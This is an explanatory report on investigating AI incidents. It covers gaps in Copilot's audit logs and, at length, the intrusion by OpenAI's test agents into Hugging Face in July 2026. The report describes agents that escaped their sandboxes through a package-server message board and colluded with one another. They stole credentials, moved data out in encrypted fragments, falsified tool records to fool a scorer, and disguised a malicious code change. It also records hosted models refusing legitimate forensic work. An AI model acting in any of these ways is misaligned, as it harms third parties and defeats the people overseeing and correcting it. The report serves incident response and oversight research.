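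The gap also hurts people who did nothing wrong. An employee accused of reading a file can't clear herself by pointing out that the log has no record of it. A hospital can't use the log alone to show that nobody read a patient's file through Copilot.

The default retention period of 180 days made this worse. A company that read Korman's post on the day it appeared could look back only to 20 February 2025, so its log no longer covered roughly the first half of the year since Bargury's talk.

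### Other records that might fill the gap

Microsoft 365 keeps other traces of Copilot's use, and none of them fully replaces the missing file name.

| Record | What it could add | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retained prompts and answers | What the user asked for and what Copilot disclosed | The company must have kept them, and the text may not name the file |
| Sign-in records | The account, the time, the device and the login checks | Nothing about files |
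| The user's chat history | The conversation as the user saw it | Copilot may have shortened it |
| File permissions | Which files Copilot could have opened for the user | Not which ones it did open |

The retained text of prompts and answers is the most useful evidence. If an answer contains figures that appear only in the price list, Copilot almost certainly read the list, even if the audit log doesn't show it. Investigators can search this text with eDiscovery, but they need to know which words to search for. A search for the file's name will find nothing if the user asked for "the latest prices" and Copilot answered without naming its source.

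Copilot's answers are also stored in hidden compliance records in the user's mailbox. When Office 365 IT Pros examined some of these records after the fix, the usual preview of the answer was blank in several. The raw records contained the answer in an easily decoded form, along with a list of the files Copilot had consulted. That list would be a good substitute for the missing audit entry, but it appeared to be a recent addition, so records from the affected period may not have it.

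Microsoft's *Investigate and delete Copilot activity with eDiscovery* explains that people with the Search And Purge role can also delete Copilot interactions, for example after a data leak. An investigator should therefore check who held that role before concluding that a conversation never took place.

The audit log itself omits the text of prompts for a good reason. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* points out that administrators could otherwise read employees' conversations, and that an attacker who took over an administrator's account could collect company secrets from the log. The guide's example of a sign-in record shows a login that passed a second identity check but came from a device the company didn't manage. Such a record can help establish whether the account's owner was the one using Copilot, but it doesn't show what that person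 read.

Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found the same limit in a related product, Copilot Studio, which lets companies build their own agents. In August and September 2025, Microsoft's log failed to record four kinds of change to these agents, including removing the login requirement and switching off the record of conversations. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and stopped it from recording what they asked, and the log would have shown neither change. Knowles recommends searching sign-in and activity logs for people who used Copilot Studio during the gap. This search identifies people to question, but not which settings any of them changed.

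Microsoft fixed all four kinds of entry by October, but when Knowles and her colleagues at the monitoring company Datadog tested again, two had become unreliable. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it could not reproduce the problem. Companies can test the log themselves by making a known change and checking that it appears, but a successful test doesn't guarantee that the log will still work a month later, and it can't repair entries from earlier months.

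### Confidential emails, January and February 2026

Companies can attach a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to an email, then set a data loss prevention policy that keeps Copilot from using anything with that label. The next fault, in early 2026, caused Copilot Chat to read labeled emails in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such a policy.

Microsoft told customers about this problem in a service notice, CW1226324, on 3 February. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes the notice's explanation that a "code issue" allowed Copilot to pick up the emails "even though confidential labels are set in place". Redmond missed the problem until a reader mentioned it in a comment on his website, even though the notice showed that his own organisation was affected.

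In the first alert, which The Stack saw, Microsoft wrote only that Copilot Chat was "improperly summarizing email messages". An administrator could easily have taken that to mean the summaries were bad. The wording probably contributed to the alert going largely unnoticed for two weeks, until BleepingComputer reported on it. Microsoft had found the cause and begun to deploy a fix much sooner, within three hours of logging the issue.

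A week after the first alert, Microsoft gave the start date as 21 January. Office 365 IT Pros takes this as the day customers first reported the problem, which would mean the fault is older. The Stack found it unclear whether the date referred to those reports or to the update that broke the policy. TechInformed notes that the public copies of the notice don't give the number of affected customers or emails. On 18 February Microsoft said it was contacting "a subset" of affected users, but what it told them isn't public.

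Customers could probably work out for themselves which emails Copilot had used, if the log was working. The AccessedResources field covers emails as well as files and includes their labels. A company could search for every Copilot record that lists an email with the "Confidential" label, then check which of those emails came from the two folders. The retained answers would show how much of each email Copilot had repeated. Nobody appears to have published such a search, so it isn't certain that the log captured these emails correctly.

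Two details could mislead someone running it. When Microsoft (2025) announced the email policy, it said the preview version did not support alerts or audit records, so a company that had joined the preview might find no record of the policy working even before the fault. The policy also applied only to emails sent from 1 January 2025 onwards, so Copilot could summarise a confidential email from 2023 even when the policy was working correctly.

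Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren’t already authorized to see". That is plausible, since Copilot was summarising emails for the people who had written them. The notice also appeared on a support dashboard for health service staff in England. According to GMX's *Microsoft acknowledges its AI-powered workplace assistant mistakenly accessed and summarised confidential emails*, the health service told the BBC that the emails stayed with their creators and that no patient information had been exposed.

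Microsoft's further claim that its "data protection policies remained intact" is harder to accept, because Copilot wasn't applying the policies even though they were still switched on. Redmond wanted a post-incident report that established whether the error had always been there or had come in with a later change. Customers would then know how far back to search.

### Microsoft's reasons for silence

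Microsoft therefore notified customers of a fault that mostly showed people their own emails, but not of one that had left gaps in their audit logs. The first of its two reasons for not assigning a CVE to Korman's finding is the weaker, because EchoLeak had received a CVE that June even though a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that "no customer action is required".

The flaw's severity rating is a better reason for not issuing a CVE number. Korman concedes that Microsoft's policy doesn't require one for a flaw it rates as only "important", although he thinks the policy is wrong. He reads the CVE programme's rules as calling for a number whenever someone other than the supplier needs to assess the risk. By that test, a hospital that relies on the log to comply with HIPAA, the American health data law, would have needed to know about the flaw.

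Besides issuing CVEs, Microsoft can notify customers through its Message Center, where it posts notices for administrators. It has done so for a far smaller error in the same log. In December 2025, according to a copy of the notice from PUPUWEB (2025), Microsoft told customers that one entry showed a Microsoft email address instead of "Microsoft Corporation". That notice required no action either. The decision on the CVE, right or wrong, doesn't explain why Microsoft couldn't post a similar message in August.

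A warning before 17 August would have spread the trick while it still worked, and Microsoft let Korman publish the day after the fix. No public report identifies anyone who used the flaw to hide a theft, although a theft that left no record of the file would be hard to report. Korman's company sells monitoring, so it benefits when customers worry about gaps in their logs. Neither the lack of known thefts nor Korman's commercial interest was a reason to keep quiet once the flaw was fixed.

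Korman's case for notice is much stronger, because customers could have acted on it even though they had no software to install. They could have reopened investigations that relied on the absence of an audit entry, and corrected any statements to a court or regulator that relied on the same thing. They could also have saved stored prompts and answers that were due for deletion. Under the default settings, the last audit entries from before the fix expired in mid-February 2026.

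## Hugging Face, July 2026: the affected party's reconstruction

Hugging Face runs a platform where people publish and download AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers behind it. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, so it had to reconstruct the break-in without an operator to ask for transcripts. In the Replit, Amazon and PocketOS incidents, everyone knew from the start whose agent was involved.

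The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents targeted Hugging Face because they expected to find material there that would help them with the test. Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's involvement on 20 July, four days after disclosing the intrusion.

### A weekend inside the servers

Hugging Face's servers open the datasets that users upload so that visitors can preview and search them. The agents uploaded datasets that made these servers return their own files, including tokens, and later run the agents' commands.

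The intruders broke in on Saturday 11 July. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the consultancy noze, they had full control of one machine by 19:53 UTC. At 22:43 a single stolen credential gave them administrator rights over several server clusters because the account behind it was misconfigured. By Sunday they had access to the company's private network and source code. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July.

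Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported the break-in on Thursday, 16 July. It explained that the company used a language model to sort security alerts, and that correlating several signals had exposed the compromise. According to noze's summary of the fuller account the company published later, several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but their priority stayed too low and nobody put them together in time. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late. One of the repairs announced on 16 July suggests that it did, since urgent alerts would now reach a responder within minutes, "any day of the week".

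Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It still didn't know which model the agents had run on. It thought this could have been either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The company thought the software around the model looked like a tool for security research, which turned out to be a good observation. On 20 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the model was still unknown.

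### Two sets of logs

Hugging Face published the detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary. Responders recovered about 17,600 actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. They grouped these actions into about 6,280 clusters.

Most of this evidence came from a sandbox that a third party had left open on the internet. The agents had taken it over before reaching Hugging Face, and they ran the campaign from there. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face's responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox. The summary doesn't explain how the responders got the logs or whether the sandbox's owner agreed.

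They then matched the commands in those logs with Hugging Face's own logs from its API, the servers that process datasets, and the containers in which the affected programs ran, and neither set of logs would have been enough alone.

| What an investigator needs | Logs from the outside sandbox | Hugging Face's own logs |
|---|---|---|
| The preparations of 9 and 10 July | Yes | At most, visits to the public platform |
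| The commands, in order, including failures | Yes, if they went through this sandbox | Only those that reached Hugging Face |
| What the agents were working on | Partly, because the logs included answers submitted to a test | No |
| Which server and container a command affected | Only as far as the agents found out | Yes |
| Whether a command took effect | Only from the output the agents read back | Yes, if the system logged it |

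The outside logs were decisive because the sandbox had no direct connection to Hugging Face's servers. The agents passed results through the company's API and through datasets on its public platform, then read them from the sandbox. In Hugging Face's logs, much of this would have looked like a server reading and writing datasets as usual. Without the outside logs, the company could have found that something was wrong with particular servers, but would have struggled to put the commands in order or connect them to one campaign.

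The agents had administrator rights on the sandbox, so they could have altered its logs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) later found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that agents in the same test had researched how to fake or delete their own transcripts. Matching entries against Hugging Face's logs guards against tampering for commands that reached the company, but not for the first two days, when most of the activity was elsewhere.

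The recovered logs were also incomplete. On 16 July Hugging Face wrote that it had analysed "the full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. By 27 July it described "some of the agent logs" and counted only the actions it had recovered. OpenAI's later technical report describes agents that took other routes, including one that used a public screenshot service to read data from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's summary refers throughout to "the agent", but Wijk and colleagues, who had access to OpenAI's transcripts, counted about 700 agents that took part.

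The number of actions an agent takes is a poor measure of harm. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face found most of the agent's actions failed. Adrien Carreira, one of the timeline's main authors, said that the agent had sent every destructive cloud command with an option that makes the cloud service simulate the action instead of carrying it out. An investigator who saw only the command names would have concluded that the agent was trying to destroy servers.

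### Language models as analysts

Reading 17,600 actions by hand was impractical during an emergency, so Hugging Face gave the log to its own analysis agents. It first tried to run them on commercial models hosted by their providers. The work meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked it because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone launching one. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

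The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. They used it to reconstruct a timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days. That evidently applies only to a first pass, since the detailed timeline took until 27 July.

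Decoding the agents' messages made the largest measurable difference. The agents had split, encrypted and compressed much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the team eventually identified after reproducing the encryption key. The agents may have taken others. Any company that searches its logs for its own passwords after such an attack could therefore badly underestimate its losses.

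Hugging Face described one check on this work, in which it matched the agents' actions with its platform logs. Neither the first disclosure nor the summary of the timeline gives an error rate or mentions people reviewing a sample of the model's results. This hardly matters for some tasks, because their results are easy to verify. A wrong key produces gibberish, and the agents' messages carried a checksum, a number that shows whether the content has been decoded correctly. The company can also check its records for any token that the model lists as stolen.

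Separating real damage from decoys is harder to check, and a mistake could leave an intruder's software in place. Responders had trouble with this because the agents had left code from their security test all over Hugging Face's systems, and it resembled a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the responders rebuilt any system they had doubts about, roughly a third of the infrastructure. Its source is a post-mortem by an industry body, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), that drew on information from Hugging Face. The rebuilding was expensive, but it meant that the company's recovery didn't depend on anyone, human or model, classifying every file correctly.

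Hugging Face advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before they need it. It did not blame safety measures on hosted models as such. It also pointed out that using GLM-5.2 kept the many working credentials in the attack log on its own servers, which would be an advantage even if no provider refused requests.

### The credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked

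Even with the outside logs, Hugging Face could not identify the operator. The link came from a request for help.

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, to ask as a customer whether the break-in had affected its data. (Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives the date as 16 July.) Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity by agents in the company's own test environment. The staff traced some of it to a storage account at an outside service, which the report calls "Organization 1", and found Hugging Face credentials among the files there.

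On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke these credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. The two companies had been separately investigating the same agents.

OpenAI's report says only that this match made a shared incident "possible", and that caution is justified. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them. OpenAI has not said whether the two matching credentials came from that dataset or from inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face had also begun replacing secrets as a precaution, so it may have revoked credentials that had not been stolen.

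Two further matches made the case much stronger. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the hostname, or network address, of OpenAI's Artifactory, a server that supplies software packages to agents under test. An unrelated attacker might have found the same leaked credential, but it is very hard to explain why that attacker would also have used the same storage account and left traces of an OpenAI server.

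Hugging Face may therefore have held a clue to the operator's identity before OpenAI contacted it on 17 July. It isn't clear whether anyone could have recognised the clue, because Hugging Face removed internal hostnames from its published timeline. The clue didn't come up when the companies spoke. OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, and neither company yet had a reason to compare evidence.

OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

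### What changed after 16 July

Hugging Face revised several statements from its first disclosure and then corrected parts of the timeline. Dubach tracked many of the edits in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Subject | 16 July | 27 July and later | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was behind it | Unknown | OpenAI's agents, during a test | The matches of 20 July |
| Duration | A weekend | About four and a half days, of which two and a half inside Hugging Face | The longer figure includes preparations elsewhere |
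| Way in | Two ways of running code | One way of reading files and one of running code | Closer analysis |
| Customer data | Still under assessment | Five datasets, plus records of searches | Hugging Face had finished its review |
| Source code and packages | "Verified clean" | Agents could write to source code, but no unauthorised change shipped | The first statement covered only published packages and container images |

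Most of these changes added detail to a statement that had been reasonable at the time. "Over a weekend" fairly described the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face. The confusion about duration began when the company later published the longer figure for the whole campaign.

The corrections Hugging Face made after 27 July matter more to other parties. It had named Modal, the cloud company that hosted the outside sandbox, in a way that suggested the agents had hacked it. By 29 July it had clarified that the agents had not compromised Modal's own systems but had used a program that one of Modal's customers had left unsecured. The sandbox used the name of CyberGym, a benchmark for security skills. On 30 July Hugging Face explained that an unknown third party had deployed the sandbox with an opening that the original CyberGym doesn't have. It also said that the maintainers of ExploitGym,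 the benchmark OpenAI was using, had no part in running the test.

In the same edit, the company weakened its description of the five customer datasets. It had described them as containing answers to the test, but now wrote only that their names and files suggested a connection. noze's summary still gives the older version, so anyone quoting the timeline should check which version they are reading.

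Forlini calls the edit about Modal quiet. Dubach is more favourable and considers dated corrections a sign of good reporting, since readers can see what the company knew at each point. Hugging Face disclosed much more than Replit or Amazon did, including mistakes of its own that no outsider could have discovered.

### What the agents reached

The agents opened five customer datasets. According to Dubach, they also reached an internal database, service credentials, production clusters and a small number of source-code repositories. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to open stores of credentials and keys, but the agents read one stored secret that contained 136 keys.

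OpenAI's technical report offers a partial check on this, because OpenAI could draw on the agents' own records. It says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and accessed services including the company's internal messaging platform. The check isn't fully independent, since OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. The two accounts also differ in places. According to noze, the stolen credential of 11 July gave administrator access to several clusters. OpenAI's report describes equivalent access to one cluster and says the agents created a privileged container in another.

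Hugging Face had strong evidence for some of its reassurances. The company compared its published packages and container images with their expected digests, which are fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. A matching digest shows that nobody has altered the file, provided the agents couldn't also alter the list of expected digests.

Other findings mean only that investigators saw no trace:

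- **Bulk copying of the database.** Hugging Face found none in its network flow logs, which record how much data machines exchange but not what it contains. Such logs can reveal one huge transfer. They are less useful against small amounts of data hidden in normal traffic, and the agents moved data this way. According to OpenAI, they encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive from CyberGym, split it into five parts and uploaded these to a public dataset.
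- **Changes to the database.** The company found none from the machines it examined, which leaves open what might have come from any others.
- **Changes to source code.** noze reports that the review found no unauthorised commits or branches. OpenAI's report says that agents modified a private repository and proposed a change there, and that the proposal was closed and its branch deleted without being merged. The two can be reconciled if Hugging Face meant that nothing remained or reached a product. A branch that no longer exists won't show up in an inspection of the repository, though the hosting service's audit log may still record it.
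- **Other customer data.** OpenAI reports that one agent read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models. It doesn't name the dataset, so outsiders can't tell whether it is one of the five.

The reconstruction begins on 9 July, the date of the earliest recovered logs. OpenAI later disclosed that on 26 May other OpenAI agents had found six exposed Hugging Face tokens, used them to create a repository on the platform, and set up a small program there to relay web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July break-in.

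## OpenAI, July and August 2026: the operator's records and an outside investigation

Hugging Face could work out what the agents had done to its servers, but OpenAI held the transcripts of their runs, including the chains of thought. OpenAI had built both models involved, and the agents broke into parts of its own research systems, so it was the operator, the provider and an affected party. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and three outside researchers published the results of an investigation they had carried out on OpenAI's premises.

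### A package server becomes a message board

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, where each was supposed to work alone and most had no internet access. They still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, its package server. The agents shared credentials for this server, so they could see files that other agents left there.

The message board began by accident, during training. By OpenAI's account, an agent needed files it couldn't reach for a spreadsheet task on 8 May. It tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through Artifactory and left a file on the server while trying. OpenAI's list of events includes an earlier file, from 20 April. On 12 May, another agent, which lacked a protein database, left a note asking whoever found the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory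 to reach the internet, partly with the notes' help.

OpenAI had three chances to notice before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing public shows whether the team reported it |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to a security test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
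| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that someone had gained administrator rights on it | OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted the tests on 7 July |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to explain, because the responders had by then identified both the board and the test. Yet OpenAI wrote that in early July the board was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Both can be true if OpenAI failed to pass on to those leaders what its tools and staff had detected in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. "Failed to act on" fits better than "missed", since staff saw something each time. OpenAI has published neither the June alert nor the on-call staff's reasoning.

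OpenAI's two publications of 26 August also differ in how they describe these signals. The technical report says some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have" done so.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors.

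### What the rebuild erased

On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory that lacked the shared credentials and blocked the known route to administrator rights. According to OpenAI's blog post, the switch had the "side effect" of clearing the message board. By 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages, using folder names.

Replacing a compromised server was reasonable, but it left the later inquiry unable to see most of what had happened before. The outside investigation formally covered the period from 26 June, when agents first gained administrator rights on Artifactory, but Wijk and colleagues worked almost entirely with data from 7 July onwards. They saw one transcript from before the rebuild, in which an agent discovers an existing board and reads what appear to be instructions from another agent. They could not examine what else was on that board or how many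 agents used it. OpenAI assured them that they were not missing any critical step from the ten days before the rebuild.

It isn't clear how much of this evidence is permanently lost. OpenAI told the investigators that the switch had erased all the messages, but wrote in its technical report that it had "preserved" the old server's storage. The report also gives the time of the first post on the old board to the minute, so some record of it survived. OpenAI may have kept a copy of the old messages after the agents lost access to them, but if so, the investigators never received it.

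As with Lemkin's rollback, the safe order is to copy first and repair afterwards. OpenAI did save a copy of the second board on 20 July, and much of the outside investigation relies on that copy.

The rebuild accidentally showed that the agents' habit of starting a board did not depend on reading old messages. They had none to guide them, yet they started a new board within about two days of the tests resuming. OpenAI's explanation is that the main model had trained during the weeks when the first board was open, and that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. The old messages would have helped outsiders test that explanation by showing how closely the July agents repeated what others had done in May and June.

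### Six days on site

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had planned one two-day visit but made three visits totalling six days, because they kept finding gaps in the data as they wrote their drafts and OpenAI invited them back to fill those gaps.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Main weakness |
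|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Nobody outside OpenAI knew how complete they were |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | They covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Small gaps in most transcripts |

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as the names of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search finds agents doing what investigators already know about. For the third visit, OpenAI used a broader rule and supplied every transcript of the test from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location.

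The fuller set changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of their records. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a joint project, was the name of an agent.

The copy of the message board contained about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, because entries were short and agents had to split each file across hundreds or thousands of them. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages, and estimated that a few thousand more were among the entries they couldn't classify. The agents therefore wrote far less to one another than the number of entries suggests.

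The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, only an approximate start and end time for each run. OpenAI said it couldn't recover the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for points where an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking its computer's date, and spaced the steps in between evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 and then, twenty steps later, 10:10, they would estimate 10:05 for the tenth of those steps.

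To test this method, the investigators hid times they knew and estimated them from the neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because the investigators could run it only where they had known times, and those tend to be clustered. In sparse stretches and near the ends of transcripts, an estimate can be hours off, and the largest error in the trials was about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

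The reconstructed times are therefore accurate enough to show when the attack grew and faded, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first. The investigators found three agents that seemed to have falsified records before the agent whose method the others copied, and they give inaccurate times as one possible explanation.

### How complete were the transcripts?

Because even a large collection of transcripts can be missing the important ones, Wijk and colleagues picked messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. A complete collection would include the agent that wrote each message.

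On the second visit the transcripts failed this test. Of 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search identified who wrote only three of those. OpenAI later identified the writers of six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. This showed that the investigators had been studying a minority of the activity, and OpenAI put together the larger set.

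They repeated the test on the third visit with 100 new messages, leaving out fragments of files. An AI analyst found the exact tool call that had written 93 of them. For six more it identified the likely author, or an agent whose script had probably posted the message, but not the moment of writing. It couldn't find the author of the last one. (The rows of the published results add up to 101, so one of them must be off by one.) The investigators drew two estimates from this:

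| What the estimate measures | Result in the sample | Stated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Messages whose author is among the transcripts | 99 of 100 | "Well over 95%" |
| Messages whose writing appears in a transcript | 93 of 100 | "A bit over 90%" |

The difference between the two is the agents whose transcripts exist but are incomplete. Some transcripts end before their agents stopped posting messages. Others are missing a stretch because the agent's sandbox was reset to an earlier state. A reset also returned the agent's memory to that state, and one agent reasoned about messages it had evidently written but didn't remember sending.

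In a sample of only 100 messages, a result of 99 is statistically compatible with a true share as low as about 95%, and a result of 93 with a share anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The sample alone therefore doesn't quite justify "well over 95%". The lower figure has some independent support, because a separate estimate put the activity lost to resets at 3–4%.

Neither percentage covers the whole incident. The sample came from one message board, so it excluded agents that never posted there and conversations held elsewhere. Agents also communicated through datasets on Hugging Face, an outside storage service and other parts of Artifactory. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised messages on Artifactory. The investigators thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen but did not check it carefully.

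### Transcripts as evidence

About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that the agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But skilful falsifications are harder to find, and the search missed at least one agent that the investigators knew had falsified records.

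In the Replit and PocketOS cases, outsiders never saw the full transcript, which was the record they most needed. The OpenAI investigators had about 1,300 transcripts but couldn't treat them as conclusive. OpenAI kept the transcripts where the agents apparently could not edit them, and the investigators found no case of an agent changing an entry afterwards. But secure storage can't correct an entry that was false when the system recorded it. A transcript contains the results that the agent's computer reports, and an agent that has taken control of that computer may be able to influence those results.

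The remedy is a second record from a system the agent did not control. The coverage test provided one for messages, because each of the 93 traced messages was on the server as well as in a transcript. Hugging Face's logs provided one for commands that reached its machines, but commands that stayed inside an agent's own sandbox may have no second record.

The message board itself might have been altered, because agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran Artifactory by 19 July, a day before OpenAI made its copy. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the copy.

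OpenAI wrote that none of the falsification attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but the investigators found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. These statements can both be true if the monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI meant only changes made afterwards. OpenAI should clarify this because it now relies on monitors that read agents' reasoning and tool actions to catch future incidents.

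### Looking for answers or for the scorer

In July, most people thought the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised OpenAI's account this way, and Fortune (2026) added on 29 July that the agents might not have considered it cheating. The theory fitted what Hugging Face could see, because the agents had targeted datasets that seemed connected with the test. But an agent that wanted to know how the test was scored might have targeted the same datasets.

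The chains of thought made it possible to tell these motives apart. In the ExploitGym benchmark, an agent must attack a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. According to Wijk and colleagues, within four hours the agents had found a way to calculate the flags for every task without attacking the programs. This was more than two days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

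The agents inferred from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and would fail them for calculating it. They kept going to find out how the scoring worked, and thought Hugging Face might hold the scorer's code or records of earlier runs.

To measure this, the investigators had AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, allowing more than one motive per agent. The analysts found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. When they had to choose one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

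These figures are uncertain because the investigators had no time to check the labels, and because an agent might look for another agent's records either to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had treated it. The order of events is better evidence, because agents that already had a flag did not need to steal one. OpenAI confirmed in its blog post that many agents continued the attack "even though they had already found the correct flag days before".

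The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so any of them could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated, and the break-in could not have improved their scores.

The difference in motive affects what OpenAI has to fix. Dealing with tasks that have no honest solution would help more than hiding the answers better, which would not have stopped agents that already had them. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. It now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

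Earlier experiments showed that a chain of thought can leave out what drove a decision. But the chains of thought in this case deserve more weight than the confessions of Replit's and PocketOS's agents, because these agents wrote them before acting, many wrote similar things, and their actions were consistent with what they wrote. A search for agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer found none.

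The agents' reasoning also indicates that they knew they were cheating. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators often found agents writing that their actions were not what the task intended, and found none that treated the attack as part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### AI agents as investigators

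The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, especially as many were millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free access. As at Hugging Face, the model's security filters interfered with the work at first, but OpenAI could switch them off. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check properly. Greenblatt "semi-jokingly" called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

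Some of the errors were plain mistakes. One analyst left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Errors of judgment were harder to catch. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it sound harmless. The AI analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have been too harsh because the agent had received approval from the message board, although that approval came from the other agents on the board.

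GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, although it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. Hugging Face had avoided this problem by using GLM-5.2, which had no part in the attack. To do the same, the OpenAI investigators would probably have had to run an open-weight model on OpenAI's premises or show OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

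The errors affect some findings more than others. The coverage test is fairly reliable because anyone with access can compare a message with the tool call that supposedly wrote it. The labels for motive are less reliable. The weakest findings are those that rely on analysts having found little, such as the conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive people. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool records entirely.

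Wijk and colleagues think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they say a similar investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators, including one that OpenAI had requested. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. They did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how well the company responded. Axios contrasted the narrow dates with the warning signs that OpenAI's staff had seen since May. Because the investigation was limited to the later period, no outsider has published an examination of the missed warnings.

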